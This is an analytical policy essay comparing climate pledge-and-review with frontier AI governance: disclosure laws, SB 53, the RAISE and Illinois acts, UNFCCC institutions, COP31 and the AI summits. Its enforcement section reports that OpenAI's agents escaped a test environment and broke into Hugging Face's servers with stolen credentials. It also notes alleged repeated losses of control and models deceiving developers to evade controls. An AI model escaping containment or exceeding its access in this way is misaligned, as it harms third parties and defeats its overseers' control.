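Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Farm Bureau Federation argued that California's climate disclosure laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On 9 November 2026, the federal appeals court in San Francisco let the state enforce reporting on scopes 1 and 2, but held that the scope 3 and financial risk requirements were probably unconstitutional. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls the decision a partial victory for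 the business groups. California can still require reporting on the emissions that are easiest to measure, but the blocked scope 3 requirement covers most of a carmaker's emissions.

### Did compulsory disclosure cut emissions?

The best studies suggest that mandatory disclosure reduced companies' emissions by about 8%. Companies couldn't choose whether to disclose, so these studies avoid self-selection, the main weakness of research on net-zero pledges.

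*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used emissions data from the EU's carbon market to compare companies subject to the UK's 2013 rule with similar European companies that weren't. Its method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in each group's emissions, which removes any trend the groups share. The paper estimated that the rule reduced emissions by about 8%, with no significant change in the companies' gross margins.

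The result is striking because the carbon market's registry already published emissions for each plant. The rule made companies add up their emissions and report the total in their annual reports, where shareholders would see it. But power stations are a poor test of this effect, because the UK also raised their carbon costs in April 2013. The EU also caps total emissions in its carbon market, so other companies could eventually use the permits that the UK group no longer needed. The rule's effect on Europe's total emissions may have been smaller than 8% as a result.

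Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that American industrial plants cut their emissions by 7.9% after the government published them. Large emitters had to start measuring in 2010, but the first figures were not published until January 2012, so Tomar could separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing. Measurement alone did not appear to reduce emissions. Plants seem to have made cuts after seeing how they compared with their peers, partly because they worried about future laws.

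An 8% cut in emissions is a good result for a reporting rule, though far less than the 1.5°C goal requires. Tomar's explanation is less encouraging for AI, because AI companies can't yet compare their test results the way plant operators compare tonnes of emissions.

### What the AI laws require

Four jurisdictions now legally require a frontier safety framework like the ones companies promised at Seoul, or accept one as a way to comply. The American entries in the table come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

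| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
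| Framework goes to | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public | The public |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its use of them | Company describes its use of them | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

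The EU's voluntary code, published in July 2025, is one way for companies to show that they comply with binding rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Those that sign the code can use it to show compliance, and those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show it some other way. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there is hardly any enforcement record yet.

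California's law is the closest to the Seoul text. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. If it redacts a published document, it must explain why as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. A developer also violates the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it did so in good faith and with good reason.

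SB 53 therefore makes a company's own promises enforceable. This goes further than the Paris Agreement, but SB 53 likewise sets no minimum for what a company must promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework, along with its reasons, within 30 days of the change. Like the penalty in the four-country game, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less.

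The fines are also small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set fines for a first violation at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million.

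#### How the bills shrank, and then grew

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to win over its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes. Lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually cause harm.

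The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed required safety protocols to be reasonable, a minimum standard that California's SB 53 lacks. Governor Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments (IAPP, *The new frontier*), which brought the act much closer to SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026).

Illinois reversed the trend in July 2026. From 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the framework requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The White House accord's reported terms don't require this publication. Illinois will also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement.

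The state laws may not last as written. A December 2025 executive order aims to replace them with a national policy, though KPMG notes that it is unclear whether the federal government will challenge these three. The climate ruling suggests that a court that lets a state require companies to count emissions, but not to describe financial risks, might also object to making them describe catastrophic risks. The comparison is inexact, since an AI framework describes what the company itself does, but a developer could still use this argument to challenge SB 53.

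### Enforcement so far

SB 53's first year produced accusations but no reported fine. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking abilities with long-range autonomy (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). When a law holds a company to its own framework, vague wording in that framework protects the company. The group's complaint about the Astra models followed in September.

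The law's reporting duty failed its most prominent test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

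This is because most of the incidents the definition covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, and this counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because it applies only to incidents that meet much the same definition.

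California sued OpenAI anyway, on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, that it failed to follow its internal policies, and that it misled the public by promising strict controls.

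OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. If the state wins on the deception claim, a company's voluntary safety promises could expose it to more liability under an ordinary consumer law than SB 53 does. The cases against KLM and TotalEnergies worked in a similar way.

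The incident reports that companies file are exempt from California's public records law, but the state must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather such evidence before writing stricter rules. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but the evidence will be limited if the reporting threshold excludes hacks like this one.

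### Is pre-release testing already a licence?

The strongest American control on AI models may come from outside these laws. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

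This reading is partly right, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for weeks will think hard before refusing a voluntary test. But a licensing law would normally forbid release without approval, state the conditions for getting it and allow an appeal. The order does none of this, and two interventions in one summer don't make a general rule. "Voluntary testing backed by a threat" describes the arrangement better. Companies have a stronger reason to cooperate than under any of the pledges, but they know less about what they have to do to pass.

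### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

SB 53 itself is the best evidence that voluntary pledges help bring about mandatory rules. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The TCFD's recommendations likewise began as a voluntary list that few companies completed and became a duty in UK law. In both cases, lawmakers had a voluntary text to copy and evidence that companies could comply, and the gaps in voluntary practice gave them a reason to act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws of this kind, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting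 point.

But the dates don't show that pledges caused these laws. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and California's SB 1047 was before the legislature by February 2024, months before the Seoul commitments in May. SB 53, the California law that followed the commitments, was also weaker than SB 1047. The immediate reason is that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but company frameworks gave lawmakers a milder alternative to write into law.

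Experimental evidence suggests that pledges can delay law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. These survey responses don't show that any law failed, but they suggest that a pledge with full membership and weak terms is the most likely to prevent stricter rules. The AI pledges of 2026 have weak terms but incomplete membership, and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack keep drawing attention to what the pledges leave out.

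Pledges seem to have influenced what the laws contain more than whether they passed. That helps when companies have promised something useful, but it can also set the legal minimum at whatever they were already willing to do. Lawmakers can go further, as Illinois did when it required independent audits in July 2026, two months before six companies promised at the White House to hire auditors.

Congress could settle the question for the United States. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill has not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. The pledges would look like preparation if Congress eventually required published audits nationwide, but they would have helped remove a stricter rule if Congress overrode the Illinois law and left companies with the accord.

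## Does a pledge cycle need a standing institution?

No organisation officially records the AI pledges, asks companies for the next round or follows up on late filings. The climate system has permanent bodies for this work, and they kept its pledge cycle going in November 2026, when governments at COP31 failed to reach a political deal. These bodies haven't made countries pledge more, as the third round of NDCs showed. But an AI pledge cycle probably needs at least a registry, fixed dates and a rule for handling unfinished business, because each AI summit so far has dropped much of what the previous one started.

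### What carries on between summits

A COP lasts about two weeks a year. The table lists what continues for the other fifty.

| Permanent part | What it does | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC secretariat | Prepares meetings, chooses review teams, adds up the pledges | None for the summit pledges |
| Two subsidiary bodies | Negotiate details and draft decisions for the COP | None |
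| NDC registry | Keeps every country's current and earlier plans | METR's unofficial list of frameworks |
| IPCC | Assesses the science | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel |
| Draft Rule 16 | Puts unfinished items on the next agenda | None |

The secretariat in Bonn has employed about 450 people in recent years. Governments fund its core budget, which pays for 181 of these staff, and other money, including earmarked donations, pays for the rest. In June 2025 governments approved a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, 10% more than for the previous two years, according to ThePrint. The secretariat had asked for €92.2 million, and its proposal estimated the full cost of its essential and recurring tasks at €109.8 million (UNFCCC, 2025). Governments agreed to pay for about three-quarters of the work they had assigned. The secretariat has to find donors for the remainder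 or leave it undone, and UN auditors have warned that relying on donations causes problems.

Every government can take part in the two subsidiary bodies, one for implementation and one for scientific and technological advice. At their June 2026 session in Bonn, they took up the previous COP's decisions and prepared the next set (Raman, *Global Turmoil Shadows Bonn Climate Talks*, 2026). Governments agreed on a package of texts about support for communities that depend on fossil fuels, but their talks on a global goal for adaptation were "stuck, stalled or deferred", according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). COP31 adopted decisions on both subjects five months later.

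The IPCC is separate from the UNFCCC. Hundreds of scientists write its reports without pay, and a full set takes five to seven years. Governments approve each summary line by line, which makes the summaries hard for them to disown but also gives them a say in when the reports appear. Throughout 2024 and 2025, governments failed to agree on whether the next main reports should be ready for the stocktake that ends in 2028. In November 2026, scientists writing those reports warned in an open letter about the reports' timing and a shortage of funds, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026).

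The COP presidency, by contrast, rotates every year among the UN's regional groups. Türkiye and Australia both wanted COP31 and negotiated for three years before agreeing to split the role, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *the global mutirao cop30 outcomes and key takeaways*. Türkiye hosted the conference and Australia led the negotiations. A presidency can choose themes, decide whom to consult and draft a political text. Türkiye and Australia chose electrification as a theme, and around 80 countries signed up to a target for it outside the formal talks. But a presidency can't drop an agenda item it dislikes, because the treaty and earlier decisions determine much of the agenda in advance.

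### What survived COP31

COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the longest COP in history. At least 32 countries rejected the presidency's "Antalya pact", according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). The pact was a cover decision, an overarching political text that presidencies add to the formal negotiations. *Media reaction* also corrects the common claim that the conference agreed on nothing. The presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of these agreements moved the Adaptation Fund, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, fully under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief describes several of the outcomes as fairly limited or procedural, so the count of 36 slightly overstates what the conference achieved.

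Governments also failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions faster, on guidance for NDCs and on how the UNFCCC makes decisions. Under draft Rule 16, any item left unfinished at a session goes automatically onto the next session's agenda unless the COP decides otherwise. Chatterjee and Kung report that the presidency applied the rule to all three, so nobody had to persuade the next host to take them up.

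The collapse did not change any deadline for transparency reports, the stocktake or new NDCs. These dates come from the treaty and earlier decisions, so governments would have needed a new agreement to cancel them. The need for consensus makes such agreements hard to reach, whether they would strengthen the cycle or stop it.

However, Rule 16 only keeps a subject on the agenda and doesn't bring governments any closer to agreement. The rules of procedure themselves, for example, are still a draft. Their adoption has been on the COP's agenda for about thirty years because governments disagree about when to allow majority votes. In the meantime, governments apply the other rules provisionally.

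#### Who was to blame

The EU and its allies blamed oil producers for wrecking the deal. The Brussels Times' *COP31 has been 'held hostage by oil-producing nations,' says EU presidency* (2026) reports that accusation from Darragh O'Brien, climate minister of Ireland, which held the EU presidency. Saudi Arabia led the resistance to any mention of fossil fuels, and the pact left them out while calling for more carbon capture. Panama, the Marshall Islands and other vulnerable countries refused to endorse the pact. Several negotiators told Reuters that Saudi officials had unusually close access to the conference presidency.

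Oil producers and some developing countries blame the EU for the collapse of COP31. CP24's *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse* (2026) reports that Haitham Al Ghais, the head of the oil exporters' group OPEC, wrote that the producers were not the ones who walked out. The COP president, Murat Kurum, named the EU's focus on fossil fuels as a key obstacle, along with disputes over finance. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, cite unnamed sources who say that the EU claimed 130 countries wanted a roadmap away from fossil fuels in the text, but that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support it. Keating (2026) writes in *Why UN climate talks collapsed this weekend*, a journalist's newsletter, that the EU's hard line on climate finance backfired.

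The two accounts mostly describe different stages of the same process. Oil producers kept fossil fuels out of the draft by threatening to block consensus, and the EU and its allies then blocked consensus themselves because of that omission. A different presidency might have found better wording, but it would still have needed both sides to agree.

### What the American exit changed

The United States has begun to leave two layers of the system. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026, ended its duty to file NDCs and transparency reports. The withdrawal weakened the world's total pledge but didn't stop the cycle. Most countries that filed third-round NDCs did so after President Trump announced the withdrawal in January 2025.

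In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the UNFCCC and the IPCC. A country can leave the UNFCCC one year after giving formal notice, and it then no longer has to report its emissions under the convention or contribute to the core budget. The United States had already missed the April 2025 deadline for its emissions inventory while it was still a party to both the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement.

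The second exit, from the UNFCCC, would be harder to reverse. President Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement in 30 days in 2021, but only parties to the UNFCCC can join that agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would require a new Senate vote.

The American share of the core budget is 22%, or about €18 million over two years. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a private foundation, has pledged to cover it, according to CMM's *Countries Agree to Increase Climate Budget* (2025). China's share has risen from 15% to 20%. The secretariat can therefore keep working, but it now relies on one foundation for its largest contribution, and a foundation can withdraw funding sooner than a government can leave a treaty.

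The United States sent no delegation to Antalya, and Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) reports that observers thought this helped Saudi Arabia. This is plausible if they had in mind an American delegation that favours climate action. But a delegation from the current administration might well have sided with the oil producers, so its absence may have made little difference to the pact.

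### AI summits start again each time

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat and no equivalent of Rule 16, so the host decides what happens to the previous summit's business. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, and more than two dozen governments promised to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks by the same deadline.

France hosted that summit in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) recounts how the programme widened to subjects such as AI's energy and water use, and tools for less widely spoken languages. Many companies published their frameworks around the deadline, but no official body collected them or listed who was late. The summit declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and the UK didn't sign it. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where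 nobody asked the Seoul signatories for a second round of frameworks.

France and India had defensible reasons for turning to other subjects when they hosted. Most countries don't build frontier models, and they have more at stake in jobs, languages and access to AI than in the details of a safety framework. Climate talks also cover a wide range of subjects, and fights over finance often crowd out emissions. But the NDC deadline remains in place even when a COP spends its final nights on finance, whereas the Seoul promises had no further deadline once the hosts changed the subject.

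Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and its government set out broad plans in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Nothing obliges Switzerland to put the Seoul promises on the agenda. If it chose to, companies would be renewing their frameworks 28 months after the first deadline, and the governments' promise on thresholds would be more than three years old.

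### Which AI body could do the work?

Several AI bodies continue to work between summits. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the IPCC. Governments asked for it at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The first full edition, which 96 experts worked on, appeared in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The experts decide what it contains, and governments don't approve it line by line, so it can appear far more often than IPCC reports. However, it depends on the UK's AI Security Institute for its secretariat.

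The network of state AI institutes, launched in 2024, has ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan and the EU, but not China. Members have run joint tests of models. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the other two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms and write a yearly report that may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other participants, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The UN bodies have the broadest membership, but the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, voted against appointing the panel's members.

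The table also includes the OECD, because it already runs the Hiroshima reporting framework.

| Body | Could it keep a registry? | Could it run a review? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Not easily, since it gathers evidence, not filings | Of the whole field, much like a stocktake |
| Network of state AI institutes | Yes, though without China | Yes, with new powers and companies' consent |
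| UN scientific panel | Outside its present task | Of the whole field only |
| Global Dialogue | No | It could host a public question session |
| OECD | Yes, it already publishes companies' answers | Not now, since it doesn't check them |

The OECD could start a registry soonest. It already has permanent staff and a website that holds company reports, so it would mainly need to add a fixed deadline and keep superseded frameworks online. If a company then quietly dropped a promise, the old version would still be online, as countries' earlier pledges are in the NDC registry. Finnair left no such record when it dropped its 2020 target.

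Review is harder. The state institutes have the technical skill, and some already test models before release with the developers' agreement, but each belongs to a government that may want its own companies to win. The UNFCCC deals with a similar problem by using experts from several countries. AI reviews could do the same. For example, the UK's institute could lead a review of an American company, and Japan's could review a British one. Companies and their governments would worry about foreign officials seeing secrets, so these reviews might start with published frameworks and test results before moving to model weights or unreleased models.

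### The case against permanence

The most serious objection is that a permanent institution may need everyone's permission to act. A single country can block a decision at a COP, and former US vice president Al Gore called it "literally insane" that Saudi Arabia has a de facto veto. *UN Climate Chief Says Global Talks Need a Reset* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that after Antalya, secretariat head Simon Stiell called for a reset of the talks, while independent experts proposed new voting rules. An AI institution with the same rule could be unable to act whenever one leading company or its home government objected.

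But a permanent institution doesn't have to run on consensus. If parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, can't reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. And much of the routine work in the UN climate process needs no new decision. For example, the secretariat posts each country's climate pledge, or NDC, without asking other countries for permission. An AI registry could work the same way if its founders agreed on the format and the dates at the start.

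The second objection is that a standing institution would be too slow. Perlo points out that the Paris Agreement took 21 years of COPs, and argues that AI moves too fast for a similar process. Informal deals can be quicker. The White House accord had deadlines about nine weeks after its signing, whereas governments needed three years to agree on the Paris Agreement's reporting rules. But the accord's speed depended on six companies and one administration. A small permanent office wouldn't have prevented that deal, and it could have recorded the terms and, after the last deadline, asked which companies had met them.

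If an AI registry had the same core staff and core funding per participant as the UNFCCC secretariat, which serves 198 parties, the 20 Seoul signatories would need about 18 people and €4 million a year. This estimate is rough, since much of the secretariat's work is organising negotiations, and testing frontier models would cost far more than filing documents. AI super PACs spent more than ten times that €4 million on the 2026 midterms. Finding a suitable funder would be harder than covering the cost. Companies that funded their own reviewers would recreate the auditors' conflict of interest, and a body that relied on one government could lose its budget after an election.

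## Where does the comparison between climate and AI break down?

The comparison is weakest for risks where one careless AI developer can undo everyone else's caution, because pledge-and-review lets a few parties stay out or fail to deliver. AI also has no agreed measure of risk. But AI has two advantages over climate, since only a few companies build the most advanced models and governments can force those companies to act. Supporters and opponents of an AI version of the Paris Agreement disagree strongly about how much each of these differences matters.

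### Who wants an AI Paris Agreement?

In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes an agreement that would give responsibilities to companies as well as states. Commitments would be updated regularly, as they are on climate. Palacio would add mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of the riskiest systems, and political bodies that could impose consequences on parties that ignored their commitments. These additions borrow from nuclear control, and they would remove some of what made the Paris Agreement easy to join. Governments accepted review of their national climate pledges partly because the reviewers couldn't punish them.

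*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a legal paper, argues that imposing goals doesn't increase participation and that complete freedom to set goals doesn't produce results. It proposes a different compromise, a layered agreement with separate arrangements for each domain, phased in over time. This could help because companies might agree on how to test for cyberattack skills long before they agree on how to measure loss of control.

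Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* says a broad agreement would be valuable as a sign that diplomacy is still possible, but notes that most experts who compare climate and AI would rather copy the IPCC than a treaty. AI now has both an international safety report and a UN scientific panel, largely in line with that advice, but neither can make a company act on its findings.

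Critics of using the Paris Agreement as a model for AI mostly object that it is too soft. Perlo calls it a "meager pact" and wants governments to start serious talks on binding AI rules at the next summit, so that a text is ready if severe risks become concrete. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with audits for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a power to pause development. Browne (2025), in *The Paris Agreement’s weakness is also its strength*, defends the agreement's softness for climate policy, pointing out that the Kyoto Protocol had penalties and failed partly because of them. Kyoto is a weak precedent, though, because it exempted China.

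### When nine out of ten keep their promise

The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three kinds of global problem in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, since the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to contain it. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one country's best effort.

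AI has problems of all three kinds. The table compares climate with two of them, using invented figures for ten parties.

- Ten countries each emit 100 million tonnes a year and pledge to halve that.
- Ten companies each have a 10% chance of causing a disastrous accident in a given year, independently of one another, and pledge safeguards that would cut it to 1%.
- Ten companies each have a model that lets an attacker succeed in 20% of attempts, and pledge safeguards that would cut this to 1%. The attacker can use any of the ten models.

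| | Nobody keeps the pledge | Nine keep it | All ten keep it | Share of the possible improvement achieved by nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 1,000 million tonnes | 550 million tonnes | 500 million tonnes | 90% |
| Chance of at least one accident | 65% | 18% | 10% | 85% |
| Attacker's success rate | 20% | 20% | 1% | 0% |

The accident row is surprisingly close to the climate row. A single developer can cause a disaster, but each developer that becomes safer removes one possible source. Pledge-and-review can therefore reduce accidents even if a developer breaks its pledge, though the remaining 18% might be intolerable if the accident were severe enough.

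Deliberate misuse is different, because attackers look for the model with the weakest safeguards. In the extreme case, nine companies could spend heavily on safeguards and achieve nothing because a tenth offers an equally capable model without them. But the tenth company's model may be less capable. If attackers using it succeed in only 5% of attempts, even without safeguards, the other nine companies have achieved 79% of the possible improvement. Their caution then delays the harm until the tenth company catches up.

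The 90% figure for climate is also a best case. The tenth country might emit much more than the others, and Barrett notes that polluting industries may move to countries that don't act.

In a weakest-link problem, each party has good reason to do its part if all the others do, whereas in the public-goods game a player gains by holding back no matter what the others do. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, for example, the last one had good reason to eliminate it too. A pledge can help with a weakest-link problem by reassuring each party that its effort won't be wasted. AI companies fit this pattern only partly, because a careless company keeps the extra sales while the harm from an attack falls mostly on other people.

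Safety research can benefit every company even if only one does it. If one company finds a better way to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes it, the others can use it whether or not they kept their own promises. Pledges to share such research therefore need far fewer reliable signatories than pledges to prevent misuse.

### AI has no tonne

Pledge-and-review works less well for AI because there is no common unit, which makes it harder to set goals as well as to report progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which range from 0% to 99.9%. Some estimates refer to human extinction and others to a permanent loss of control, and many have no time frame. Nobody could set a temperature goal if forecasts of warming varied that much.

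Computing power is the most promising substitute for tonnes of carbon dioxide. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that would cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Governments can define such a cap precisely, but computing power is a poor measure of risk. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the same cap and build a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, causes about the same warming regardless of who emits it or how much engineering improves.

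Finke describes a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough to relax a cap. This might be more accurate than setting a fixed date, but governments could dispute the panel's verdict, while they couldn't dispute that a date had passed.

A clear number has drawbacks too. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, describes how many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, though the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When warming exceeded that level for a single year, in 2024, campaigners had to explain that the effort was not lost. AI companies will probably face the same problem if they adopt one threshold for "dangerous" models.

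### A handful of developers

More than 190 states have joined the Paris Agreement, whereas a few companies lead in AI, which should make pledge-and-review work better for AI. Six companies can read one another's reports and notice a missing one much more easily than 190 governments can. In Harstad's model, a small group also has little need for very weak pledges.

The advantage shrinks if the leading developers belong to rival powers. Perlo notes that the dispute between the US and China over climate duties never involved the kind of national security fears that drive the AI race. An article in Harvard International Review suggests that both countries may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. But rivals' positions can change. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that China helped sink the Copenhagen talks in 2009 and now makes more than 80% of the world's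 solar panels.

The number of developers may also grow. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. They recommend preparing society to withstand harm from these systems as well as controlling development. A pledge among today's leading developers will therefore be most useful in the next few years.

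### Is there a next round?

A shorter review cycle than the Paris Agreement's can deal with AI models that change in months. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) describes a problem that is harder to fix. Cooperation on climate builds up over decades of small decisions, and a country that misses its 2030 target still has to face the others in 2035. In a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, the winner might gain a lead that nobody could reverse. If so, a company that broke its pledge in the decisive year would not have to worry about the next review.

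The same post makes the good point in reply that a company that races carelessly may lose control of what it builds, so winning could be worthless. If all the companies believed this, they would have much better reasons to cooperate. They would need convincing evidence of this danger, though, and a hidden flaw in a model doesn't provide it the way climate damage does.

AI has had visible failures, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but so far developers have been able to respond to them and go on to another round of pledges. Companies can use such incidents to strengthen what they promise next, but pledge-and-review is poorly suited to a mistake that can't be corrected. To prevent one, a company needs a rule that makes it stop before it trains or releases a model that could cause it.

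Speed also affects how much notice a party should have to give before leaving. The United States had to wait a year for its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to take effect. Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty on computing power, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. With a longer notice period, the cap might still bind members while an outsider caught up with them.

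### Companies have governments above them

The clearest way in which AI is easier than climate is that AI companies are subject to governments, while a country that misses its NDC answers to no higher authority. The US Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw models, but nobody could order the United States to close its coal plants. Pledge-and-review can therefore be a step towards law for companies, whereas governments adopted it for climate because they couldn't agree on anything firmer.

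Governments may not want to use this power. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states are wary of regulating AI aggressively for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Each government is then tempted to wait for others to act first, much as countries are with emissions cuts. National law works well against accidents at a country's own companies, but it can't stop an attacker from using a model built under laxer rules abroad.

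### Could AI copy the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol solved much of this problem for the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it in 1987 and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

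Several conditions besides cheap substitutes helped. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists an easily understood danger (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, so a factory couldn't move to one of them and keep selling to members. Poorer countries received money and technology, which Grey and Segerie say made cooperation attractive to them.

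Some dangerous AI products have safer substitutes. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons can still do nearly everything its customers pay for. But no such substitute exists when the dangerous ability is also the valuable one. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to anyone who wants to repair or exploit them.

Governments also have trade leverage over AI developers, who need advanced chips and customers abroad. Participating governments could bar a company from their markets unless it published its audits. Today's trade agreements are far from this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* finds that their AI clauses rarely go beyond declarations, and several restrict governments' power to demand source code, which could hinder inspections.

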